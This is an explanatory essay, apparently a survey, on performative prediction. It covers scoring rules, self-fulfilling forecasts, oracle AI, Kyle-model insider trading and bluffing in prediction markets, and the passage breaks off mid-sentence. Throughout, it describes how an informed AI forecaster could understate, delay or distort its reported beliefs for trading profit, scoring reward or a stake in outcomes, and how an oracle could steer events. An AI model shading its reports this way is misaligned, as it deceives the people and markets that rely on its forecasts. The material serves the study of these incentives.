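# Why an informed AI forecaster may understate, delay or distort predictions that move outcomes

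## Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can change the event it is about. If a navigation app warns of heavy traffic on the ring road, some drivers take another route and the jam may never form. The effect is usually too small to matter, but it grows when many people trust the forecaster and act on its numbers. A forecaster whose numbers move prices or decisions may then have an incentive to report something other than what it believes.

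*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers look at the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. A high number frightens them into withdrawing, which makes a run more likely, and a low number calms them. Suppose the editors tell the AI to report what it believes, and it thinks a run has a 30% chance if the paper prints nothing. In the example, printing 30% reassures readers a little and lowers the chance to about 25%, so the forecast is wrong as soon as it appears. Printing 25% instead lowers the chance to about 20%, so that forecast is wrong too. The AI has no single belief to report, because the chance it assigns to a run depends on the number the paper prints.

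Researchers call a prediction performative when making it changes the probability of what it predicts. The term came into machine learning in 2020, but economists were already arguing about the problem in the 1920s.

### Informed forecasters, shading and oracles

Here, an informed forecaster is a person or AI system that knows something relevant that its listeners or the market do not. Shading means reporting a belief one does not hold, or trading as if one held it, because of the effect the report will have.

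Suppose an AI works out from satellite pictures that frost has probably ruined an orange crop, and puts the chance at 90%. It understates its forecast if it says 65%, or if it buys fewer orange juice futures than its belief would justify. It delays its forecast if it keeps quiet until it has finished buying. It distorts its forecast if it announces that the crop looks healthy so that the price drops and it can buy cheaply. Although the forecast cannot change the crop, it changes what other people think and pay, which is enough to give the AI a motive.

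Shading is defined by why a report differs from the forecaster's belief, so an honest mistake doesn't count. But a system may come to shade its reports without a plan, or anything we would call an intention, if training rewards it for reports that happen to have useful effects. Saying that an AI "believes" something is also an assumption, which Oesterheld and colleagues make openly. They suppose that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model, which its reports either match or don't.

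Forecasts that change outcomes interest people who work on AI safety because of a design called oracle AI, a system that only answers questions or makes predictions. A very capable system that cannot send messages, place orders or move money has fewer ways of doing harm. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Forecasting shows one reason why. Even if engineers seal off the computer, people must receive its answers for it to be useful, and a forecast can change what they do.

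Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety researchers), imagine a highly trusted oracle asked to predict the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, people sell and prices fall, so either prediction comes true. If a reward determines which prediction the oracle gives, the oracle is steering the market just by answering a question.

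### Paying for honesty when the report has no effect

For events that take no notice of forecasts, statisticians have long had a good way of getting honest probabilities out of an expert. A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays the forecaster, once the outcome is in, so that reporting its true belief maximises the payment it can expect. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns less. Two such rules are in wide use. For a yes-or-no event and a reported probability p, they are:

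- Brier score: −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not
- logarithmic score: ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

Both scores are zero at best, so they are easiest to think of as penalties. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens. When developers train large language models to predict text, they minimise this score with its sign reversed.

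Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. If it reports 70%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The penalty rises to 0.22 if it reports 60% or 80%, and to 0.30 if it reports 100%. Honest reporting also minimises the expected logarithmic penalty, which is 0.611 at 70%, 0.632 at 60% and 0.639 at 80%. Some sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration instead, such as one that gives a forecaster who reports probability p a score of p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry. The expected score is then 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1, so a forecaster who believes 70% maximises its expected score by reporting 100%.

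For a forecaster with belief q who reports p, the expected Brier penalty splits neatly in two:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part is the uncertainty of the event, and the second is the squared difference between the forecaster's report and its belief. A forecast of rain doesn't affect the first part, so the forecaster does best by reporting what it believes.

That argument treats q as fixed. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, in one of the theory's founding papers: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote the line in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and add that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. The assumption is harmless in weather forecasting.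 But if q changes when p changes, the forecaster can influence both parts of the penalty, and closing the gap is no longer the only way to reduce it.

### The response function and its fixed points

To say what honesty means for the newspaper's AI, one needs a rule that gives the probability of a run for every number the paper might print. Call this the response function, f, so that f(p) is the probability of the event once the forecast p has been made public. For rain, f is flat. For the bank, Oesterheld and colleagues use

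f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

and a few values show how it behaves.

| Chance of a run that the paper prints | Chance of a run once readers have seen it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

The two columns agree at 10%, 60% and 90%. These are the fixed points of f, where f(p) = p, so the forecast is accurate after its own effect is counted. Oesterheld and colleagues use the fixed point as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on a published forecast if it equals or nearly equals the true chance, but can conclude nothing from it if the gap could be any size.

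The 60% forecast is unstable. If the AI publishes 61%, the true chance becomes 61.2%. Publishing a corrected number every day would move the forecast up towards 90%, or down towards 10% if it started at 59%.

The fixed point is an incomplete standard of honesty because more than one forecast can meet it. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest by this test, but not equally good for the depositors. An AI that chose between them based on their consequences would decide what happens to the bank without misstating any probability. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this. They write that a very capable oracle would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.

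If f rises with p, a higher forecast makes the outcome more likely, and if this effect is strong enough, the forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it causes its own accuracy. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. If f falls as p rises, a confident forecast tends to be self-defeating, as when a warning of rising Covid-19 infections leads a government to impose measures that prevent them.

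Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the difference to the audience. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since each wants to withdraw their money before the others do. Drivers who read a traffic forecast are hermits, because each wants to take the road that the others avoid.

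### When an honest forecast exists

There may be no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified version of the epidemic case, in which policy makers impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%. Infections are certain to be few with distancing and many without it. A forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0, and a forecast of 50% or less makes it 1. Any forecast published is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. They report that this predicament is called the prophet's dilemma.

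In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this sort of difficulty made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes two replies from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered a price that depends on its own published forecast. Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or create sympathy for the underdog. Both replies use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists if the reaction to the forecast is continuous and bounded.

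For a yes-or-no event, the proof is short. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because f(0) is a probability, and at most 0 when p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. If f has no jumps, neither does the difference, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, where f(p) = p. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to events with more than two outcomes.

The epidemic example escapes the proof only because its policy makers switch at a single number. Suppose instead that they grow steadily more likely to act as the forecast goes from 40% to 60%, so that f falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over that range. Now 50% is a correct forecast. It is also a very delicate one, since a forecaster who misses by a single point and publishes 51% turns the true chance into 45%. (Simon's proof is open to the complaint that votes come in whole numbers and so cannot vary continuously. That has less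 force here, because the probability of a win can vary smoothly even though the votes do not.)

Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result shows that an honest forecast exists, not that anyone can find it. They were optimistic, and concluded that the hard part of social prediction is working out what would happen if the prediction were kept private. Palacio-Vera objects that to find the correct public number, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. The correct forecast may therefore exist without any forecaster ever discovering it. Among trackers, the real obstacle is credibility, because if they fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where no correct private one was possible.

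Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. This is compatible with the epidemic example because the two use different standards of accuracy. Perdomo uses outcome indistinguishability, which roughly means that a set of statistical tests could not tell the forecasts apart from what happened over a whole record. In the epidemic example, a forecaster could alternate between 50% and 51%. Many infections would follow each 50% forecast and few would follow each 51% forecast, so the outbreaks it put at about even odds would occur about half the time. A coarse check of the record would find nothing wrong, although each forecast was off by about 50 percentage points. Perdomo also finds that accurate predictions of this sort are often undesirable,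 as in the bank example, where a forecast of 90% is accurate but ruinous.

### What can reward shading

Whether a forecaster has a reason to depart from an honest report depends on what it gains from reporting, and there are three kinds of gain to distinguish.

One reason to hold back is trading profit. A trader who knows that the crop has failed profits from the difference between today's price and tomorrow's, but the trader's own buying raises today's price and shrinks that difference. The response function may be perfectly flat here, because the buying can move the price without changing the harvest.

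Another is a score for accuracy, which is harmless when f is flat, as the rain example showed. Otherwise, the report with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. Under the Brier score, for example, the newspaper's AI scores best by forecasting 100%, which makes the probability of a run on the bank 94.6%. Its expected penalty is then 0.054, against 0.09 for an honest 10% or 90%. Although nobody gave the AI a reason to harm the bank, 100% gets the best score because near-certain events are easier to forecast accurately.

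The remaining payoff is a stake in what listeners do. A weather forecaster who also sells umbrellas gains from exaggerating the chance of rain, even though the forecast does not affect the weather. The newspaper's AI would have such a stake if its owner held shares in the bank, or if a regulator had asked for calm. An adviser who wants the client to come back next month has one too. The stake determines which way the forecast is shaded, so an outsider who does not know the stake cannot correct for the shading.

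### AI forecasters in 2026

Until recently all this mattered mainly for human experts, because AI systems forecast too badly for anyone to move money on their word. That has changed. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). (Metaculus is a website where people and programs compete to predict news events.)

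The site separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best individual people still have an edge on that test, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised ones.

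A forecaster can be skilled without being informed in the sense used here. If it repeats the market price, it has no private information to hide or distort. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) puts the best AI systems about level with elite human forecasters on that public benchmark. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at the benchmark's market questions, where entrants see the current price. Of the 527 forecasters listed in August, 442 had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters had not beaten it either.

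The companies that build these systems, however, say that they are beating the markets. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met one founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another said that his firm was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes these figures, which come from the founders themselves, but allows that the stock market result could be luck. If the figures are right, some AI forecasts contain information that market prices do not. There is similar evidence from outside prediction markets. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, tried Samaya, a start-up whose AI beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50.

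Alexander identifies the companies behind the two trading claims as Preseen and FutureSearch, which both also offer forecasts to outside users. Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 for a forecast and received it in five minutes. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes predictions from both firms and from a third, Mantic. A company that trades on its forecasts, builds its name on accuracy scores and sells advice that customers act on has all three payoffs at stake at once. This gives it a motive to understate, delay or distort predictions, but the motive isn't evidence that Preseen or FutureSearch has done so.

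## How price impact leads an informed trader to hold back

An informed trader's orders move the price against it and reveal part of what it knows. In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how much such a trader should buy and how much of its knowledge the price then reflects. Many later models of informed trading build on Kyle's.

### A single round of trading

The model has one asset, say a share, and three kinds of trader. The insider knows v, the amount the share will turn out to be worth. The insider could be a person or an AI, and may have done nothing illegal. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the value, such as needing cash. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders.

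Before trading starts, everyone except the insider treats the share's value as normally distributed with mean p₀ and variance Σ₀. The noise traders' combined order is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ, and is independent of the share's value.

The insider and the noise traders place their orders at the same time, without knowing the price they will get. The market makers see only the total of these orders and set the price equal to the value they expect given that total. Competition keeps the price there, because a rival could undercut a market maker who charged buyers more, and one who charged less would lose money on average.

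Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share in the total order. This number λ is the price impact. If the insider orders x shares, the expected price is p₀ + λx, because the noise orders average out to zero. The insider's expected profit is therefore

(v − p₀ − λx)x

An extra share earns the gap between value and price, but it also raises the price of every other share in the order. Profit peaks where the derivative, v − p₀ − 2λx, equals zero. The best order is

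x = β(v − p₀), where β = 1/(2λ)

so β is the number of shares the insider buys for each dollar by which the share is underpriced. If it went on buying until the expected price reached v, it would order (v − p₀)/λ shares. It orders exactly half that.

The market makers, for their part, have to work out how much a total order tells them about the value. With normal distributions the best estimate is a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of the value and the total order divided by the variance of the total order:

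λ = βΣ₀ / (β²Σ₀ + σᵤ²)

In equilibrium, β is the insider's best choice given λ, and λ is the right slope given β. Putting λ = 1/(2β) into the last equation gives β²Σ₀ = σᵤ², and so

β = σᵤ/√Σ₀ and λ = √Σ₀/(2σᵤ)

The left side of β²Σ₀ = σᵤ² is the variance of the insider's orders, and the right side is the variance of the noise orders. The insider therefore trades just enough for its orders to vary as much as the noise orders that hide them.

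When the market makers see the total order, the variance of the asset's value, given what they know, falls from Σ₀ to Σ₀(1 − λβ). Since λβ = 1/2, the variance halves, so the price reveals half of the insider's private information. More noise does not change this fraction, because the insider responds by trading proportionately more.

Suppose a share has a prior price of $50, its value has a standard deviation of $10, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. Then λ is half a cent per share, and β is 100 shares per dollar. If the share's true value is $60, the insider has the following options.

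| Shares bought | Expected price | Expected profit per share | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $52.50 | $7.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | $55.00 | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 | $57.50 | $2.50 | $3,750 |
| 2,000 | $60.00 | $0 | $0 |

The informed trader buys 1,000 shares. Averaged over the share's possible values, the trader's expected profit is ½σᵤ√Σ₀, which also comes to $5,000 here. This profit comes from the noise traders, who lose money because their own trades move the price against them. The market makers break even.

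Kyle proved that there is only one equilibrium in which orders and prices are linear. He left open whether there were nonlinear ones, in which the insider might, for example, ignore small gaps between price and value but trade heavily on large ones. Monteiro and Tourky (2026) proved in *The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* that there are none. They show that noise traders lose at most ½σᵤ√Σ₀ on average, whatever the insider's strategy, provided that market makers understand it and price accordingly. Noise traders' average losses reach this limit in every equilibrium, and only Kyle's strategy satisfies all the conditions for an equilibrium.

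The fraction of exactly one half depends on the asset's value following a normal distribution. AI forecasters often predict yes-or-no outcomes, and a contract on one pays either a fixed sum or nothing, so its value is not normally distributed. Monteiro and Tourky cite an earlier example with two possible values in which the price is far from a straight line. Kühn and Lorenz (2023), in *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games*, studied markets with a limited number of possible values and order sizes. They found that an equilibrium always exists if the insider can choose its order partly at random, but in general not otherwise. The motive for holding back does not depend on the normal distribution, since a trader whose buying raises the price pays more for the whole order.

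### Less precise, but unbiased

On days when the share is worth $60, its price averages $55. The market makers can't correct this apparent bias because they don't know which days those are. Their prices are still right on average in a way they can check. Over all the days when the price is $55, the share is worth $55 on average.

Suppose the total order is 1,000 shares. Half of the variation in total orders comes from noise traders, so the market makers' best guess is that the insider bought 500 shares and noise traders bought the rest. An insider would order 1,000 shares if the share were worth $60, and 500 if it were worth $55, so the market makers set the price at $55.

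The market makers take the insider's restraint into account when they set λ. If they expected it to buy 200 shares per dollar instead of 100, they would raise the price by 0.4 cents per share instead of 0.5, because each share would be weaker evidence of a large gap. The insider's restraint makes the price less accurate. At 200 shares per dollar, 80% of the information would reach the price and the remaining standard deviation would be $4.47, compared with $7.07 at 100 shares per dollar.

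Someone who reads the price therefore doesn't need to correct it for the insider's shading, because the market makers have already done so. They can do this only because they know how the insider trades. If the insider bought just 50 shares per dollar and the market makers hadn't noticed, they would still set a price of $55 for a total order of 1,000 shares, when the right price would be $54. Mistakes like this seem likely when a new AI begins trading and nobody has had time to learn how it trades.

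### Many rounds and continuous trading

With several rounds of trading, the insider has a second reason to hold back. Whatever it reveals in an early round makes later rounds less profitable. Kyle describes this as an incentive to "save" its information.

Suppose the day in the example has two rounds and the same total amount of noise, so that the noise orders in each round have a standard deviation of 707 shares. Kyle's equations then give a price impact of 0.65 cents per share in the first round. At that price impact, an insider would buy 766 shares if there were no second round. Because it expects to trade again, it buys 472, and only 31% of its information reaches the price. In the second round, it has no later round to hold back for, and half of the remaining information reaches the price.

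| Rounds in the day | Private information in the price by the end | Insider's expected profit, averaged over possible values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $5,000 |
| 2 | 65% | $6,200 |
| 4 | 78% | $7,300 |
| Continuous trading | 100% | $10,000 |

With four rounds of trading, the price absorbs 18%, 18%, 20% and 22% of the original variance in successive rounds, which is close to a steady flow. With continuous trading, the flow is exactly steady. If the day runs from t = 0 to t = 1 and Σ₀ is the original variance, the variance not yet reflected in the price at time t is (1 − t)Σ₀. Half of the information is in the price at midday and all of it by the close.

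The price impact, λ, is then constant at √Σ₀/σᵤ, or one cent per share in the example. Kyle explains why it can't vary. Suppose it fell to half a cent at noon. In the morning the insider could buy 1,000 shares in small pieces, pushing the price from $50 to $60 and paying $55 on average. In the afternoon it could sell them while the price fell only from $60 to $55, receiving $57.50 on average. That would earn $2,500 without any private information, and trading twice as much would earn four times as much. If the price impact were instead going to rise at noon, the insider would trade on all its information in the morning. Neither situation can last, so λ stays constant.

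Averaged over the share's possible values, the insider's expected profit doubles from $5,000 with one round of trading to $10,000 with continuous trading. The increase is $5,000 whatever the share is worth, and it comes from trading against the noise traders. If the share is worth $50, as the market thought, an insider with one round orders nothing and earns nothing. With continuous trading, it expects to earn $5,000 by buying whenever noise traders push the price below $50 and selling whenever they push it above. Expected profit rises from $5,000 to $10,000 if the share is worth $60, and from $20,000 to $25,000 if it is worth $70.

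Kyle's proof also weakens the idea that an insider prefers to trade slowly. When the price impact, λ, is constant, the insider earns the same from any smooth schedule that brings the price to the true value by the close. The market makers' pricing determines the steady schedule, because a constant λ is the right response to the orders they see only if the insider trades steadily.

The insider in Kyle's model has one piece of private information and knows when trading will end. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) describes a model by Chau and Vayanos in which the insider keeps receiving new information and trading never ends. As trading becomes more frequent, this insider reveals what it knows faster. Its price impact is the same whether it trades quickly or slowly, so a little impatience makes it trade quickly. An AI that updates its forecasts every hour may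 be more like this insider than Kyle's, and would then have less reason to delay.

Kyle's market makers also see all the orders in a batch at once, while market makers on many exchanges quote prices and see trades one at a time. Vives reports that Back and Baruch studied such a market for an asset with two possible values, much like a yes-or-no contract. In their model, the insider alternates at random between trading and waiting. When uninformed traders arrive often and trades are small, the result is close to Kyle's continuous market.

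### Rivals with the same or different information

Now suppose that two insiders, rather than one, know that the share is worth $60, and that there is one round of trading. Each considers how its buying raises the price it pays, but ignores how it raises the price the other pays. In equilibrium each orders 707 shares, for a total of 1,414, compared with 1,000 for a single insider. The expected price is $56.67, which reflects two thirds of their information, and their combined expected profit is about $4,700. With ten such insiders, the expected price reflects 91% of the information, and the combined expected profit falls to about $2,900.

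The effect is much stronger with many rounds of trading, because rivals will already have used any information an insider saves for later. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that insiders with the same information compete so aggressively that prices reflect most of it very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, prices reflect all of it immediately, whereas the lone insider in Kyle's model takes the whole day to reveal it.

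Rivals who each know something different have a reason to wait. Suppose one AI has studied satellite pictures of an orange crop and another has studied shipping records, and the value of the asset they trade depends on both. Each can learn about the other's information from the total order, and it learns faster than the market makers because it knows its own order and data. Vives explains that an insider who trades aggressively therefore reveals more to its rival than to the market makers. Each does better to trade cautiously and learn from the other's trades.

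*Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders* (Back, Cao and Willard, 2000) solves the continuous version of this game. From some point in the day until the close, the price contains less information when several informed traders compete than it would if a single insider knew everything they know.

One reason is that the rivals end up disagreeing. By late in the day, the market makers have a good estimate of the two AIs' combined information, but not of each AI's share. Suppose the combined information should move the price by about $10. If one AI's data account for $7 of that, the other's probably account for only about $3. So when one AI's data are better than the market makers expect, the other's tend to be worse than they expect.

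The model with separate rounds dates from 1996, but nobody had proved that it has an equilibrium until Choi and Larsen (2026) did so in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*. They also proved that the equilibrium approaches the solution of Back and colleagues as the rounds become more frequent. Their proof covers only rivals with equally good information, so it does not show what happens when one forecaster is much better informed than the others.

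AI forecasters could race to trade or hold back, depending on how much of their information others share. Systems that read the same news, or customers who buy the same forecast, have nearly identical information and should race to use it. Companies with private data have more reason to wait. A market with many AI traders therefore won't necessarily quickly reveal what they know.

### Publishing the trades

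If insiders hold back to hide what they know, one remedy is to make them publish their trades. American law requires this of company executives and large shareholders. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds such a rule to Kyle's model, requiring the insider to disclose each order before the next round.

The old strategy then can't be part of an equilibrium. If everyone knows that the insider buys 100 shares per dollar, market makers would infer from a published order of 1,000 shares that the share is worth exactly $60, and further orders would no longer move the price. But the insider could exploit this certainty by selling 1,000 shares in the first round, convincing market makers that the value was $40, and then buying an unlimited number at that price.

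The insider responds by adding a random amount to its order in every round except the last. By Vives's formulas, the insider in the two-round example buys 50 shares in the first round for each dollar the share is underpriced, plus a random number with a standard deviation of 500. If the share is worth $60, which is $10 more than its price, the insider buys 500 shares on average. But about one time in six, the random number is negative and large enough that the insider sells shares it knows are underpriced.

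The trader is willing to choose its first order at random because every first order gives it the same expected total profit. Suppose it sells 500 shares. The expected price is $47.50, so it expects to lose $12.50 on each share, or $6,250. When it discloses the sale, the market makers lower their estimate of the share's value to $45, and the trader can then expect to make $11,250 in the second round. If it buys 500 shares instead, it expects to make $3,750 in the first round and $1,250 in the second. The expected total is $5,000 in both cases.

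Vives points out that in Kyle's original market, where trades stay private, the insider has no reason to add noise. The insider takes the market makers' pricing rule as fixed, so a random addition would only move its order away from the best one. A rule meant to make trading more transparent therefore introduces a new kind of distortion.

The disclosure rule still helps other investors. Half of the information is public after the first round, compared with 31% without disclosure. The insider's total expected profit falls from $6,200 to $5,000, and under the formulas it stays at $5,000 for any number of rounds if the total amount of noise is the same. Disclosure therefore removes everything the insider would gain by spreading its trades over the day. But a single disclosed trade is a poor guide to what the insider believes, and someone who copied it would sometimes trade in the wrong direction.

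The random part disappears in the last round because the trader has no later profit to protect. *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (2026) finds the same last-round result in a market where a few market makers compete.

Cao, Ma and Ye (2012), in *Manipulation, Coordination and Competition*, studied two insiders who know different things. They found that disclosing trades always makes prices more informative, but can raise rather than lower the insiders' profits when their information is very imprecise. Each insider learns from the other's published trades, so they have less need to wait.

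An insider may also trade against its own information even without a disclosure rule. Vives cites work by Chakraborty and Yilmaz in which this can happen when the market is unsure whether an insider is present and enough trading rounds remain. In Kyle's model, market makers always know that an insider is present, which is a strong assumption for a market that an unannounced AI might have joined.

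### Traders who follow the price

Kyle's noise traders ignore the price, but many real traders react to it. Noh (2026), in *A Continuous-Time Kyle Model with Price-Responsive Traders*, adds momentum traders, who buy after the price rises, and contrarians, who sell after it rises. If market makers knew exactly how these traders respond, they could subtract those orders and set prices as in Kyle's model. In Noh's model they can't, because the orders also have a random part.

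Noh calculates that a small amount of momentum trading makes the price reveal the value sooner, and that the insider then trades less intensely and earns less. The claim about intensity is questionable because Noh assumes that the insider trades more intensely when the market is more uncertain about the value. In Kyle's continuous market, the insider instead trades more shares per dollar of gap between price and value as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. Noh's estimate of lower profit relies partly on the same assumption.

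Noh argues that a market may have more than one equilibrium when many traders follow the price. But Noh shows only that the usual proof of a single equilibrium no longer works, which doesn't prove that there are several. It is therefore still unclear how an insider should behave in a market with many programs that chase price movements.

### When the model fits an AI forecaster

Kyle's model applies to an AI forecaster under these conditions:

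- It profits from the gap between the price and the value.
- Others cannot tell its signals from those of uninformed traders.
- It can act again before the value becomes public.

An AI that trades anonymously for its owner's account can meet all of these conditions. If it trades only once, it still has a reason to understate, as the single-round example showed, but no reason to delay or add noise.

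The insider's profit depends on having enough noise orders to hide its own. If noise orders in the example had a standard deviation of 100 shares instead of 1,000, the price impact would be ten times as large. The insider would buy 100 shares and expect to earn $500. With no noise orders, it could not profit, because any order would be recognizable as the insider's.

An AI that publishes a signed forecast and holds no position earns nothing from a gap between price and value. It also can't hide among other traders' orders, as the informed trader in Kyle's model does, because readers know whose forecast it is. Kyle's reason for holding back, price impact, therefore doesn't apply. The AI may have other reasons to hold back, such as a reward for accuracy or a stake in what its readers do.

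Many real cases lie in between. Suppose an AI's owner trades on its forecasts and also publishes them. While the owner is still buying, publishing an honest forecast of $60 would raise the price of the shares it still wants to buy, so it gains by keeping quiet. Once it has finished buying, it wants the price to reach $60 as soon as possible, so it does best if it publishes the true forecast and people believe it. The public may therefore get an honest forecast, but only after the owner has finished buying.

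An AI may also know something other than whether a share is too cheap, for example that the share's price is about to become much more volatile. *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game* (Keller and Tseng, 2026) extends the model to an insider who can use such information in many related markets at once, including markets for options, which give the right to buy or sell at a price fixed in advance. An order in one market can move prices in the others, so an AI that watched its price impact in only one market would underestimate how much information its trades were revealing.

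Kyle's model does not fit every forecaster who trades. A prediction market that pays by scoring rule rewards traders for moving the price towards the outcome, which changes when it is best for them to reveal what they know. The model also assumes that trading does not change the asset's value. That is reasonable for a crop already damaged by frost, but not for a company whose lenders watch its share price, because a fall in the price may make them less willing to lend. Kyle's insider also knows how the market makers set prices and calculates its best order, whereas a trained AI may have to find a good strategy by trial and error.

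## Delay and bluffing in prediction markets

Kyle's insider profits from noise traders. A prediction market does not need them if a sponsor who wants the forecast pays for it instead. The economist Robin Hanson designed such a market, called a market scoring rule. A trader who acts only once in it does best by reporting honestly, but a trader with a second turn may gain by staying silent or reporting falsely on the first.

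### How a market scoring rule pays

The sponsor posts a starting probability, and each trader in turn may replace the current probability with another. After the event, each trader receives the score of the probability it set, minus the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the market from r to p receives

- log₂(p/r) if the event happens
- log₂((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it does not

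A negative result is a loss. The payments are in bits because the logarithms are base 2, and the sponsor sets the dollar value of a bit.

Suppose the market stands at 50% and a trader believes the chance is 80%. If it moves the market to 80%, it gains 0.68 bits if the event happens and loses 1.32 if it doesn't, so it expects to make 0.278 bits. The trader can't change the score of the probability it replaces, so it can only try to maximise the expected score of its own report. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, it does that by reporting what it believes.

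In a single round of trading, Kyle's insider stopped halfway to the true value because buying more would have raised the price of its whole order. A market scoring rule is equivalent to an automatic dealer that sells shares worth $1 if the event happens and raises its price after each tiny purchase. The trader in the example pays just over 50 cents for its first share and just under 80 cents for its last. Later purchases don't raise the price of earlier ones, so the trader keeps buying until the price matches the probability it believes is right.

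The sponsor's total payout is limited because each trader pays back the score that the previous trader received. These payments cancel, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last score and the first. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor owes at most 1 bit, however many people trade.

Other market designs give a trader reason to understate even on a single turn. Chen, Reeves and colleagues (2007), in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, studied a dynamic parimutuel market, where winners share the pool of bets and share prices move with demand. Suppose the market opens at even odds and Alice knows that someone who is certain of the outcome will trade after her. That trader will buy so many winning shares that each pays only the minimum. If Alice gives an outcome a probability p above 71%, she moves the market only to p², so 90% appears as 81% and 80% as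 64%. If p is between 50% and 71%, she doesn't trade.

### A second turn

*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) bases its analysis on a market with three turns, in which Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Both traders care only about their average profit and have no stake in any decision based on the price. They have the same prior beliefs and know how their information relates to the event, but each sees only their own information.

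Suppose a company runs a prediction market on whether a product will launch on time. It will launch on time if both the hardware and the software are ready, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready. Alice knows about the hardware and Bob knows about the software. The market opens at 25%.

If Alice reports honestly on her first turn, she moves the market to 50% when the hardware is ready and to 0% when it isn't. Her expected profit is 0.208 bits in the first case and 0.415 in the second, an average of 0.311. Bob then knows everything and takes the remaining profit, which averages 0.5 bits.

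If Alice does nothing on her first turn, Bob moves the market to 50% or 0% and earns 0.311 bits on average. When he moves it to 50%, the software is ready and only Alice knows whether the launch will happen. She then moves the market to 100% or 0% and earns 1 bit. Bob moves the market to 50% half the time, so Alice expects to earn 0.5 bits by waiting, whatever the state of the hardware.

Now suppose the event is whether a hidden coin landed heads. Alice and Bob each have a sensor that reads the coin correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The market opens at 50%. If Alice reports first, she moves it to 80% or 20% and expects to earn 0.278 bits. If she waits, Bob makes that first move. When her reading agrees with his, which happens 68% of the time, she moves the market from there to 94% or 6%. When the readings disagree, she moves the market back to 50%. Her expected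 profit from waiting is only 0.182 bits.

| | Launch that needs both parts | Two sensors reading one coin |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's profit if she reveals first | 0.311 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Alice's profit if she waits | 0.500 bits | 0.182 bits |
| Total profit of both traders | 0.81 bits | 0.46 bits |

On her last turn, Alice has nobody left to mislead, so she moves the market to the probability that follows from everything she and Bob know. Their combined profit is therefore the same whatever she does first. Her profit is whatever Bob doesn't get, so she should leave him as little as possible.

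In the coin example, she does that by telling him what she knows. Chen and colleagues show that when the sensors' errors are independent, Bob's expected profit is

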